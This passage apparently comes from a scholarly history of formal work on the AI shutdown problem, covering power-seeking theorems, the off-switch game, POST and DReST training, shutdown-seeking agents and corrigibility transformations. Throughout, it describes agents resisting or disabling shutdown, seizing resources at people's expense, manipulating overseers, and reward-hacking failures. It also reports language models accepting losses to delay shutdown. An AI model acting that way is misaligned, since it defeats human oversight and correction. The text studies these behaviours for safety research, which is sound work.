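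Milli and colleagues had already argued that a robot shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes. Neth accepts that Rob is reasonable if its initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If Rob's willingness to defer depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel room. Neth borrows Russell's example of a machine that is confident in its plan to stop climate change and goes ahead without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

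Before publishing this critique of the off-switch game, Neth discussed it with an audience at the annual workshop of CHAI, the group that devised the game.

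## The power-seeking theorems, 2015 to 2023

Utility indifference, safe interruptibility and the off-switch game are ways to deal with an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown. The power-seeking theorems are attempts to prove how common that incentive is. Omohundro had argued informally that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive and gather resources. Critics replied that a capable machine might prefer to trade with people, might become ethical as it became intelligent, or might find all it needed elsewhere in the universe.

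### A model of resources from MIRI

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) took up this dispute with a simple mathematical model. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student at Berkeley and an associate of MIRI. Nate Soares, lead author on "Corrigibility" (2015), was by then MIRI's executive director. MIRI supported the work and announced it in November 2015 as a poster for an AI and ethics workshop at the AAAI conference. Like "Corrigibility", it was a workshop paper and not part of the main programme.

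The model divides the universe into regions. The agent allocates resources to each region, acts there, and adds up how much it values the final state of every region. Some actions yield more resources than they use, such as building solar panels that eventually produce more energy than it took to build them. Suppose such an action is available in a region the agent doesn't care about, and the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal plan then takes resources from that region.

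The agent can care a little about the region and still exploit it. Suppose a meadow's resources would raise the best utility the agent can achieve elsewhere from 10 to 13. If the state of the meadow can change the agent's utility by at most 2, the agent still exploits the meadow. If the state can change its utility by 4, the theorem no longer applies and the agent may leave the meadow alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X. The agent wants as many 1s as possible and gives each region a weight. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which releases a unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X, and it can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and the only other region reads 0000. The agent changes the people's region whether it gives that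 region no weight or twice the weight of the other. If it gives the people's region no weight, it burns all four of their cells to turn the other region into 1111. If it gives their region twice the weight, it burns cells in the other region to turn theirs into 1111.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent would trade with people only while trade served its goals better than force. They admit that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already agrees with Omohundro. They also assume that the agent finds the best possible plan. Because their model places the agent outside the world it acts on, it can represent self-preservation only awkwardly, for instance by stipulating that certain states of a region leave the agent unable to do anything. The paper is more relevant to taking resources than to resisting shutdown.

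### The definition of POWER

In September 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* that machines never had to evolve and so have no survival instinct to make them want to dominate. Russell and Yoshua Bengio were among those who joined the public debate that followed. That December, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) responded in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* with a theorem about reinforcement learning that doesn't involve instincts.

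Alexander Turner was a graduate student at Oregon State University, and his co-author Prasad Tadepalli was his adviser, according to the interview podcast AXRP (2021). The other co-authors were Logan Smith of Mississippi State University and Rohin Shah of Berkeley, who later joined DeepMind's safety team. Andrew Critch of Berkeley joined as a fifth author on a heavily revised version, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). NeurIPS published it in its main proceedings and selected it as a spotlight.

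The paper defines the POWER of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over reward functions R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the maximum total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s, given the reward function R. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

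For example, suppose a robot stands at a junction and can move in one step to any of four end states, where it will stay forever. One is shutdown, and in the others it sorts boxes, carries boxes, or guards the door. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the highest of the four rewards is 4/5 on average, so the POWER of the junction is 4/5. Once the robot has shut down, it has only one possible future, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2.

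The same example shows how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is. The four rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, so each end state is equally likely to have the highest. Shutdown is best for a quarter of reward functions, and avoiding it is best for the other three quarters. With n end states besides shutdown, avoiding shutdown is best for n/(n + 1) of reward functions. The 2019 paper applied this to an 11-square grid from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. If one square represents shutdown, 10/11 of reward functions lead a sufficiently farsighted agent to avoid it.

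### The symmetry argument

The 2019 theorem required the rewards of all states to follow the same distribution. The NeurIPS version replaced this requirement with an argument about rearranging rewards.

Suppose the rewards in the junction example are 9 for shutdown, 5 for carrying, 3 for sorting and 1 for guarding. With these rewards, the robot shuts down. But there are 24 ways to assign the same four numbers to the four states. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of them, so the robot avoids shutdown in the other 18, or three quarters of the total. The proportion is the same for any four different numbers.

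Turner and colleagues prove this in general by pairing up the arrangements of rewards. If shutdown is best in one arrangement, swapping its reward with the reward for carrying gives an arrangement in which carrying is best. Each arrangement that favours shutdown has a different partner, so these arrangements can't outnumber the ones that favour avoiding it. They compare this to a vote that shutdown can't win.

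The argument extends from single end states to whole regions. In the paper's main illustration, an agent chooses between two rooms and shutdown, and each room has two places. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower place but has to leave the upper one immediately. If the places on the left are matched with those on the right, the agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and it can also stay in the upper place. The options on the right therefore include a copy of those on the left, and for any reward function, going right is at least as good as going left under most rearrangements of that function.

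"Most" here means only that at least as many arrangements are in favour as against. The theorem doesn't guarantee a share of three quarters, and Turner and colleagues left open whether more copies would strengthen the tendency.

### What the theorem assumes

A result that holds for every value of the discount rate γ requires symmetries that few environments have. The more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Rewards along the way don't affect that average, so the symmetry is needed only among the states in which the agent can end up. The theorem applies to shutdown because an agent that is shut down can never leave that state, which leaves it only one place to end up.

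The 2019 paper proves that when an agent cares only about the next reward (γ = 0) and rewards are identically distributed, no action is favoured over another. The parcel robot likewise covered its switch only when it was patient enough.

Even a patient agent may only delay shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to Pac-Man, treating each "game over" screen as a separate end state that shows the final position. A player who dies at once sees one such screen, while one who plays on can reach thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, including many unrelated to the game's usual score. But many of the end states the player can reach by playing on may be later deaths.

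Seeking POWER isn't always the best policy either. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can take a direct route to a place with access to two end states, or a detour to a place with access to those two and a third. For uniformly distributed rewards, the first place has a POWER of 2/3 and the second 3/4. But for two thirds of reward functions, the best end state is one of the two available by the direct route, so the agent has no reason to make the detour. Turner had earlier claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power, partly because he had misinterpreted one of the results.

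The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a fully observable world with a finite number of states. The authors acknowledge that trained agents rarely act optimally and that many real tasks are only partly observable. They say their results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An earlier draft presented resource acquisition as a consequence of one of the theorems.

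The assumption about goals is the most contentious. Counting rearrangements gives each of them equal weight, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that this is relevant. They worry that the bad arrangements may be hard to avoid, though the theorem doesn't measure how hard.

### A reinforcement-learning researcher among the authors

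Of the early shutdown papers, this one perhaps has the best claim to have reached mainstream reinforcement learning. The main track of NeurIPS accepted it, and Tadepalli had an established record in the field. He and DoKyeong Ok published a method for learning to maximise average reward in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1998, and average reward is the setting of the 2021 paper's most widely applicable theorem. The paper also relates its results to earlier work on Markov decision processes, including David Blackwell's 1962 results on how optimal policies change with the discount rate. The 2019 version strengthened Blackwell's results.

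Tadepalli, an established academic, helped to develop the paper's theory, but he did so as the adviser and co-author of Turner, a student with safety funding. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support work on risks from advanced technology, paid for Turner's research, and CHAI supported Turner, Shah and Critch. Only Tadepalli's support came from an ordinary science funder, the US National Science Foundation. Turner and Tadepalli had also written an earlier paper on cautious agents with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game".

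### Agents that fall short of optimal

An agent that doesn't know how to use its options gains little from having them. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a choice between going left, which leads to two end states that are easy to find, and going right, which leads to three. Two of the three on the right can each be reached only by taking one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If each end state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has more POWER on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). A real learner will probably find only one of the end states on the right, which makes the right worth 1/2 to it and the left the better choice.

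Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to agents that come within a fixed margin of the best possible result. If an action gives an optimal agent more POWER, and the advantage is large enough compared with that margin, it also gives a nearly optimal agent more POWER.

In "Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power", which also appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be close to optimal. They required only that it be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to a larger one. Their examples range from optimal agents to ones that choose at random, and include agents that learn from their environment.

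For example, suppose the robot at the junction picks each end state with a probability proportional to its reward. If the reward is 9 for shutdown and 5, 3 and 1 for the other end states, it shuts down half the time, since 9 is half of the total, 18. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and carrying makes it carry boxes half the time instead, so the robot is retargetable. Averaged over all 24 arrangements of the rewards, it shuts down a quarter of the time, although it isn't maximising anything. A robot that always shuts down, whatever the rewards, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

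Turner and Tadepalli also showed that if the outcomes that avoid shutdown contain n separate copies of the shutdown outcome, at least n times as many arrangements favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown. With three copies, the ratio is at least three to one, which matches the three quarters in the junction example.

Training doesn't set goals at random, however, and Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind tried to account for this in "Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" (2023). They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and call the set of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. They then prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid it.

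This is because training leaves some rewards undetermined. Suppose a robot has learned in one warehouse and then moves to another, where it faces a junction with four end states it has never seen. Any assignment of rewards to those four states fits its training equally well, so the earlier count applies and three quarters of the assignments favour avoiding shutdown. This setup is closer to how people build agents than a random reward function is, but it still treats the compatible goals as about equally likely. Training may well produce some of them far more often than others, in which case the count no longer gives the probability.

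### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions whether the theorems support the argument that AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity, though he doesn't dispute the proofs. He makes his case in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

That argument requires several steps beyond the theorems. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it achieve a goal, because agents usually have other goals too. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of getting caught. An agent may also want some power without wanting enough to disempower everyone else. In Thorstad's view, the theorems of Turner and colleagues support at most the claim that agents will keep their options open and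 avoid shutdown. The theorems are even compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it considers shutdown the best outcome.

Thorstad also objects to counting rearrangements. A person who meets an old lady can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values for those four acts would favor another act over helping, but nobody concludes that a reasonably decent person is likely to harm her. The count is also irrelevant to the agent, which acts on the reward function it has. It matters only if designers could easily have ended up with a different one, and Thorstad thinks that needs a separate argument. Turner and colleagues had suggested that good reward functions may be hard to specify, so the disagreement is partly about how easily designers could end up with the wrong one, which neither side's reasoning settles.

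Thorstad also objects that, even if most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, designers can make most of them favour an equally harmless outcome. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the agent has three other end states, nine twelfths of reward functions favour Dreamland.

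Turner and colleagues could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then the number of states isn't what matters, and counting them no longer supports the original claim that agents would tend to avoid shutdown. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make them safe. This objection seriously weakens any reading of the theorem as a forecast, because the share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It doesn't undermine the theorem for an environment whose states are already fixed, such as a video game.

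The objections apply to the earlier MIRI paper too. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, and compares this to grinding coffee beans every morning. In the Bit Universe, the designers choose how much weight the people's region gets, and they could make it large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already argued that the agent would still reshape the region to suit its own values. Their argument depends on the further premise that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, which Thorstad says their theorems don't support.

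In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism to informal arguments about training failures. In one known failure, an agent whose reward depended on seeing few unwatered tomatoes put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that systems with a broad understanding of language and morality are much less likely to make such mistakes, and that none of the known examples comes close to a catastrophe. As an illustration, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

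That answer is weak evidence, because a model can condemn a plan in conversation and still act differently when working on a task with access to a computer. But the agents in the theorems treat their reward functions as a complete list of what matters, and the answer suggests that a modern system may not treat its stated goal that way.

### Replies, and Turner's own verdict

Turner and Tadepalli had already offered a partial answer. They speculated that a highly trained agent might form internal goals, and that a different reward function would produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward functions would still produce agents that seek power. Thorstad objects that this goes well beyond what they proved.

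Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more sympathetic assessment, based on an abstract model from decision theory. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but thinks the claim may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do.

Turner had by then become one of the harshest critics of the original theorems. In May 2023, a year and a half before Thorstad's working paper, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post presenting the results. Turner wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. Turner had come to think of reward as a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour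 preceded it, so a trained agent need not be trying to maximise reward.

In DeepMind's off-switch test, Rainbow didn't learn the policy with the most reward, which supports this distinction. Turner made an exception for the 2022 paper with Tadepalli, which moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically.

### Empowerment

Outside AI safety, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire had introduced a similar quantity, "empowerment", in 2005, 14 years before Turner's first preprint. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe. Formally, it is the largest amount of information that the agent's next n actions can carry about its observation after the last action.

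In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach. The robot's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits at the junction with four end states and log₂ 1 = 0 bits after shutdown. In this case, shutdown reduces the robot's control as measured by both empowerment and POWER.

POWER and empowerment can differ in other cases. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether n is odd or even, so it never converges as the agent looks further ahead. In another, two states have equal empowerment for every n, although only one lets the agent choose its intermediate and final states independently. POWER distinguishes the two states because it accounts for rewards along the whole path. Turner and colleagues accept that a modified version of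 empowerment might do the same.

Turner and colleagues treated POWER as something an agent might acquire at people's expense, whereas the empowerment researchers often gave agents empowerment as a goal. Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton used empowerment in 2016 to design companions for video-game players, and in 2018 Guckelsberger, Salge and Julian Togelius created hostile characters designed to minimise the player's empowerment. Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should protect and increase human empowerment instead of following Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

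Turner and colleagues cite all three papers, along with a 2014 introduction to empowerment that Polani co-wrote, but not the original 2005 work. All of these works predate the first power-seeking preprint, so none could cite it. The NeurIPS paper also cites a 2020 study, "AvE: Assistance via empowerment", in which an assistant helps a person by increasing their empowerment. Its authors include Polani and two of the inventors of the off-switch game, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan.

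## New formal work by philosophers and university researchers, 2023 to 2026

Until about 2022, most proposals for solving the shutdown problem came from people at MIRI, FHI, CHAI or DeepMind and their collaborators, and many appeared as technical reports, preprints or workshop papers. From 2023, philosophers and university researchers with no post at those groups wrote more of the new work, and some of it passed peer review at a leading philosophy journal or a major machine-learning venue. Safety funders still paid for a good part of the new work.

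### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley published "The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists" in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. These requirements are the 2015 desiderata without the one about building obedient successors.

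Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the central theorem. Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself, and the probabilities of a press are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and will press the button if it prefers the outcome it expects after a press.

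Thornley assumes less than the 2015 paper, which dealt with agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, and that it plans by predicting its own later choices. The agent must also care only about what follows from its choice, not about whether it has tampered with the button. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference one way or the other.

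### Preferences only between equal lengths

The theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference between being shut down and staying on. Thornley developed this idea in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which published Thorstad's working paper on power-seeking. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until its shutdown. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it never prefers a longer trajectory to a shorter one, or the reverse.

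For example, suppose an agent collects coins and runs for either two steps or five. In two steps it can collect no coins or one, and in five steps it can collect two or three. Under POST, the agent prefers one coin to none in a short run and three coins to two in a long run. It has no preference between any short run and any long run, even between no coins in two steps and three coins in five.

This lack of preference differs from indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the one-coin short run and the two-coin long run, it would have to prefer the three-coin long run to the one-coin short run, because three coins are better than two, and so it would have a reason to stay on. Decision theorists call preferences with such gaps incomplete.

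POST alone doesn't determine how an agent acts when it is unsure how long it will run. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ maximises expected utility but ignores how its actions change the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. It behaves as though it were certain that it couldn't affect the probability of shutdown.

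Suppose the agent has an even chance of running for two steps or five. If it works normally, it collects one coin in a short run and four in a long one, or 2.5 on average. If it first blocks the button, it collects none in a short run and three in a long one, but the chance of a long run rises to 0.9. An ordinary agent expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 coins from blocking, so it blocks. An agent with Neutrality+ keeps the chances at 0.5 for both options, so it values blocking at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, less than the 2.5 for working normally, and doesn't block.

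The same agent can still plan ahead. It would give up its first coin to build a tool that brings in six coins in a long run, because 0.5 × 6 = 3 is more than 2.5. It also takes a possible early shutdown into account when it plans, which the 2015 design doesn't.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and three colleagues (2025) tested part of the proposal in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, published that December in the refereed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Thornley had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The co-authors worked at New College of Florida, Imperial College London and Brown University, except for one independent researcher.

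They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids, where an agent could also change how long it ran. They used a new reward function called DReST, which gives less reward each time an agent repeats a run length. In a simplified version, an agent earns 1 point for collecting every coin available at the length it chooses, and each earlier choice of that length multiplies the reward by 0.9. After one long run, another long run can earn at most 0.9, while a short run can still earn 1. An agent that can't remember its earlier runs does best by choosing between the lengths at random.

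The researchers score agents on two measures. "Usefulness" is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could have collected at that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. "Neutrality" measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

An agent choosing between two run lengths scores 1 for neutrality if it picks each half the time, about 0.47 if it picks the longer one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Thornley and colleagues found that the agents learned to be both useful and neutral.

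Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, moved on to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in grids the agents hadn't seen. Agents trained with DReST scored higher on Usefulness than ordinary agents, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. In DeepMind's off-switch test, A2C agents had learned to disable their interruptions.

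They also fine-tuned language models and gave them a new kind of choice, in which a model could accept a loss to influence when it was shut down. DReST training reduced the average probability of accepting the loss from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. The share of prompts on which accepting it was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. A Qwen model that always gave its most likely answer would therefore almost never accept the loss, but one that sampled its answers, as language models commonly do, would still accept it about 30% of the time.

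### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking theorems, accepts Thornley's proof but doubts that it supports fears of an AI catastrophe. Those fears require an agent that resists shutdown when people ask it to stop before it causes a disaster. In Thornley's model, nobody has asked the agent for anything. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would prefer to eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to.

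Thorstad adds a step to the model. Before the agent decides what to do about the button, a person can ask it to shut down. As in the off-switch game, the request gives the agent new information. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 0. If an urgent request convinces it that carrying on has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −1,000, the expected value of carrying on is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, and the agent will want to shut down.

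A request also changes what the agent's actions mean. An agent that cares about people's wishes may see nothing wrong with blocking a shutdown button in general, but object to blocking it after someone has asked it to stop. Such an agent violates Thornley's assumption that it cares only about results.

Both replies depend on the agent caring about people, or at least about the harm they warn it of. Thornley argued that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want, or to train an aversion to button tampering directly. Thorstad says it is a far step from those difficulties to an agent so unconcerned that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That is a fair criticism of the theorem as evidence of danger, but a less persuasive reason not to build in a safeguard, because people want an off switch mainly for agents whose training went wrong. Carey had raised the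 same objection to the Berkeley group's work.

Thorstad also rejects Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Modern AI systems learn general ideas that carry over to new situations, so a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in some situations may well honour them in others.

Thorstad's other main argument concerns how POST can reduce an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that delays its shutdown and collect ten coins in five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets ten coins, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. Both score the maximum for Usefulness, because each collects every coin available at whatever length it chooses. The 11% and 18% gains that Cullen and colleagues report are therefore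 not gains in total coins, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

Thorstad calls this loss a high "safety tax" and points out that it can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. In this example, though, the agent can't lose more than half of the possible coins. Neutrality+ requires the agent only to ignore its influence on how long it runs, not to choose at random. Ignoring that influence could still sacrifice a lot of value. If running out of battery counts as the end of a trajectory, a robot with Neutrality+ might not spend a minute recharging to gain a day's work.

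### An agent that wants to be shut down

Thornley wanted an agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead propose an agent whose only goal is to be shut down. They wrote an earlier draft as fellows of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, when Goldstein was at the Australian Catholic University and Robinson at the Australian National University.

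To get work out of an agent whose goal is to be shut down, its makers block shutdown and offer to remove the block in return for completed tasks. If they worry that the agent will learn to hack, for example, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code. As long as the agent can't break the code, it has to work for access. If it learns to break codes, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, which also warns its makers that it has acquired a dangerous skill.

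Goldstein and Robinson think this goal would be easier to train than most, because a reward function can directly reward the agent for shutting down. The goal should also limit a familiar problem with maximisers. An agent told to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to check. An agent that has shut down can't do this. They admit that an agent might try to disempower people first to avoid failing at its one attempt, but they expect it to judge that riskier than trying to shut down straight away.

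The training could also teach the agent the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to value pressing it rather than being off, and then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest making the shutdown goal part of the reward system, and cite work on AIXI that links always-negative rewards with shutdown-seeking.

The proposal deliberately breaks the third desideratum of 2015, which forbids giving an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that successful manipulation would only get the agent switched off, and its makers could then start again. This addresses the outcome of the manipulation, but the agent could still threaten or hurt people to get itself shut down, as Soares and colleagues feared.

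They also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development, and giving the final product a different goal once developers have tested the process. Users then wouldn't have to deal with a manipulative product, but they would lose the warning that shutdown provides.

### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

Aran Nayebi, who works in the machine-learning department and the neuroscience and robotics institutes at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. It appeared in the proceedings of a machine ethics workshop at AAAI in January 2026. Although the work came from a university department, its motive was not purely academic, because its funders include the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, as well as the Foresight Institute and the Burroughs Wellcome Fund.

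Nayebi starts from the partially observable off-switch game and adds messages from the assistant to the person. Instead of having one goal, the assistant gets a score on each of five utilities, listed here in order of priority:

1. Deference is +1 if the assistant waits for permission, and −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. Switch access falls if the assistant changes the chance that its off switch works.
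3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the assistant tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution falls if the assistant changes how well a range of other goals could be met, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task utility is the value of the work itself, which must stay between fixed limits.

The caution score adapts an earlier method by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli for limiting an agent's side effects.

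The assistant multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights differ enough that the lower priorities can't outweigh deference. For example, suppose the weights are 73, 50, 42, 41 and 1, and the task utility lies between −10 and 10. Acting without permission changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the total by 2 × 73 = 146. Raising truthfulness, caution and task utility from their lowest values to their highest would add only 84 + 41 + 20 = 145, so the assistant waits.

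Nayebi proves that in a single round, an assistant following the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and then does the task as well as it can. This holds however information is divided between the assistant and the person, so it avoids Garber and colleagues' result that a well-informed assistant may do better by not asking. The drawback is that the assistant asks every time. In Garber and colleagues' example about deleting files, an assistant that can't send messages would get 1 point by always asking, instead of the possible 1.75.

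The paper also proves that no single reward function meets all five desiderata in every world where an agent can switch itself off for a reward of 0, rewire itself to receive a very high reward, or enter catastrophic states that its reward function wrongly scores as positive. Nayebi presents the five separate utilities as the way around this, but their weighted sum is still a single number for the agent to maximise. They seem to avoid the problem because the new terms directly reward waiting and penalise interference.

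Another theorem limits the probability of a violation over many rounds when the assistant has learned its scores imperfectly and can create other agents. Its conditions, as printed, are so strict that it has little bearing on long-running agents. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest weighted task utility. One of those margins is smaller than the weight on caution, and M is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9. This means the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. With γ that low, the limit on this probability over ten rounds multiplies the combined errors by more than 400 million.

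### What no checker can decide

Nayebi then considers an agent that someone has hacked, so that its original utilities no longer apply. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules of corrigibility.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be unsolvable: no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it, behaves well in the meantime, and disables its off switch if the program stops. A checker that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

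This rules out a checker that works for every agent, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible if it covers only a limited number of steps, and that an auditor could do this check without learning the model's weights or its users' data. However, an agent that passes a check of 1,000 steps might still misbehave later.

The abstract of the paper's preprint described the design as the first implementable framework for corrigibility. The workshop version instead describes it as the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game, with the caveat that it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models. Nobody has yet shown how to learn the five scores accurately.

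### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson, of the University of Toronto and an organisation called Principled Agents, tried to make almost any goal corrigible without making the agent worse at its job. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) treats a shutdown as one kind of update to an agent's goal. The paper is in the 2026 programme of ICML, one of the two conferences where acceptance is the strongest evidence of interest among machine-learning researchers. But Hudson wrote much of it while visiting CHAI, with a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

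In Hudson's version of DeepMind's off-switch test, the agent can refuse a request to shut down as well as take a detour to disable such requests. Suppose the original goal gives these values:

| Action | Refuse shutdown requests | Accept them |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target | 10 | 5 |
| Disable the requests first | 8 | 8 |

The agent's best plan is to go straight to the target and refuse to shut down. If its makers forbid refusal, it takes the detour, because 8 is more than 5. If they reward it for accepting shutdown requests, it may take extra steps to trigger one.

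Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, which makes the detour pointless. It then replaces the agent's reward for each action with the value that action would have had under the original goal if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight is worth 10 if the agent refuses and 10.1 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8 or 8.1. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and accepts any request on the way.

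The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it loses nothing when it is shut down. Long-term planning still affects its behaviour, because the value of each action under the original goal includes all the rewards expected to follow. Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance until someone requests an update, and that no other corrigible goal does better.

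Like the agent in the 2015 design, this agent chooses its main actions as if no update will take effect. It would therefore build machines that ignore stop commands if they were slightly cheaper. Hudson's second version also lets the agent refuse updates to other agents it creates, and penalises it for creating any that aren't corrigible. This assumes the designers already know which actions would create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition for later work. The method also gives the agent no reason to avoid disabling updates if doing so has no downside, so designers have to give it at least a slight one.

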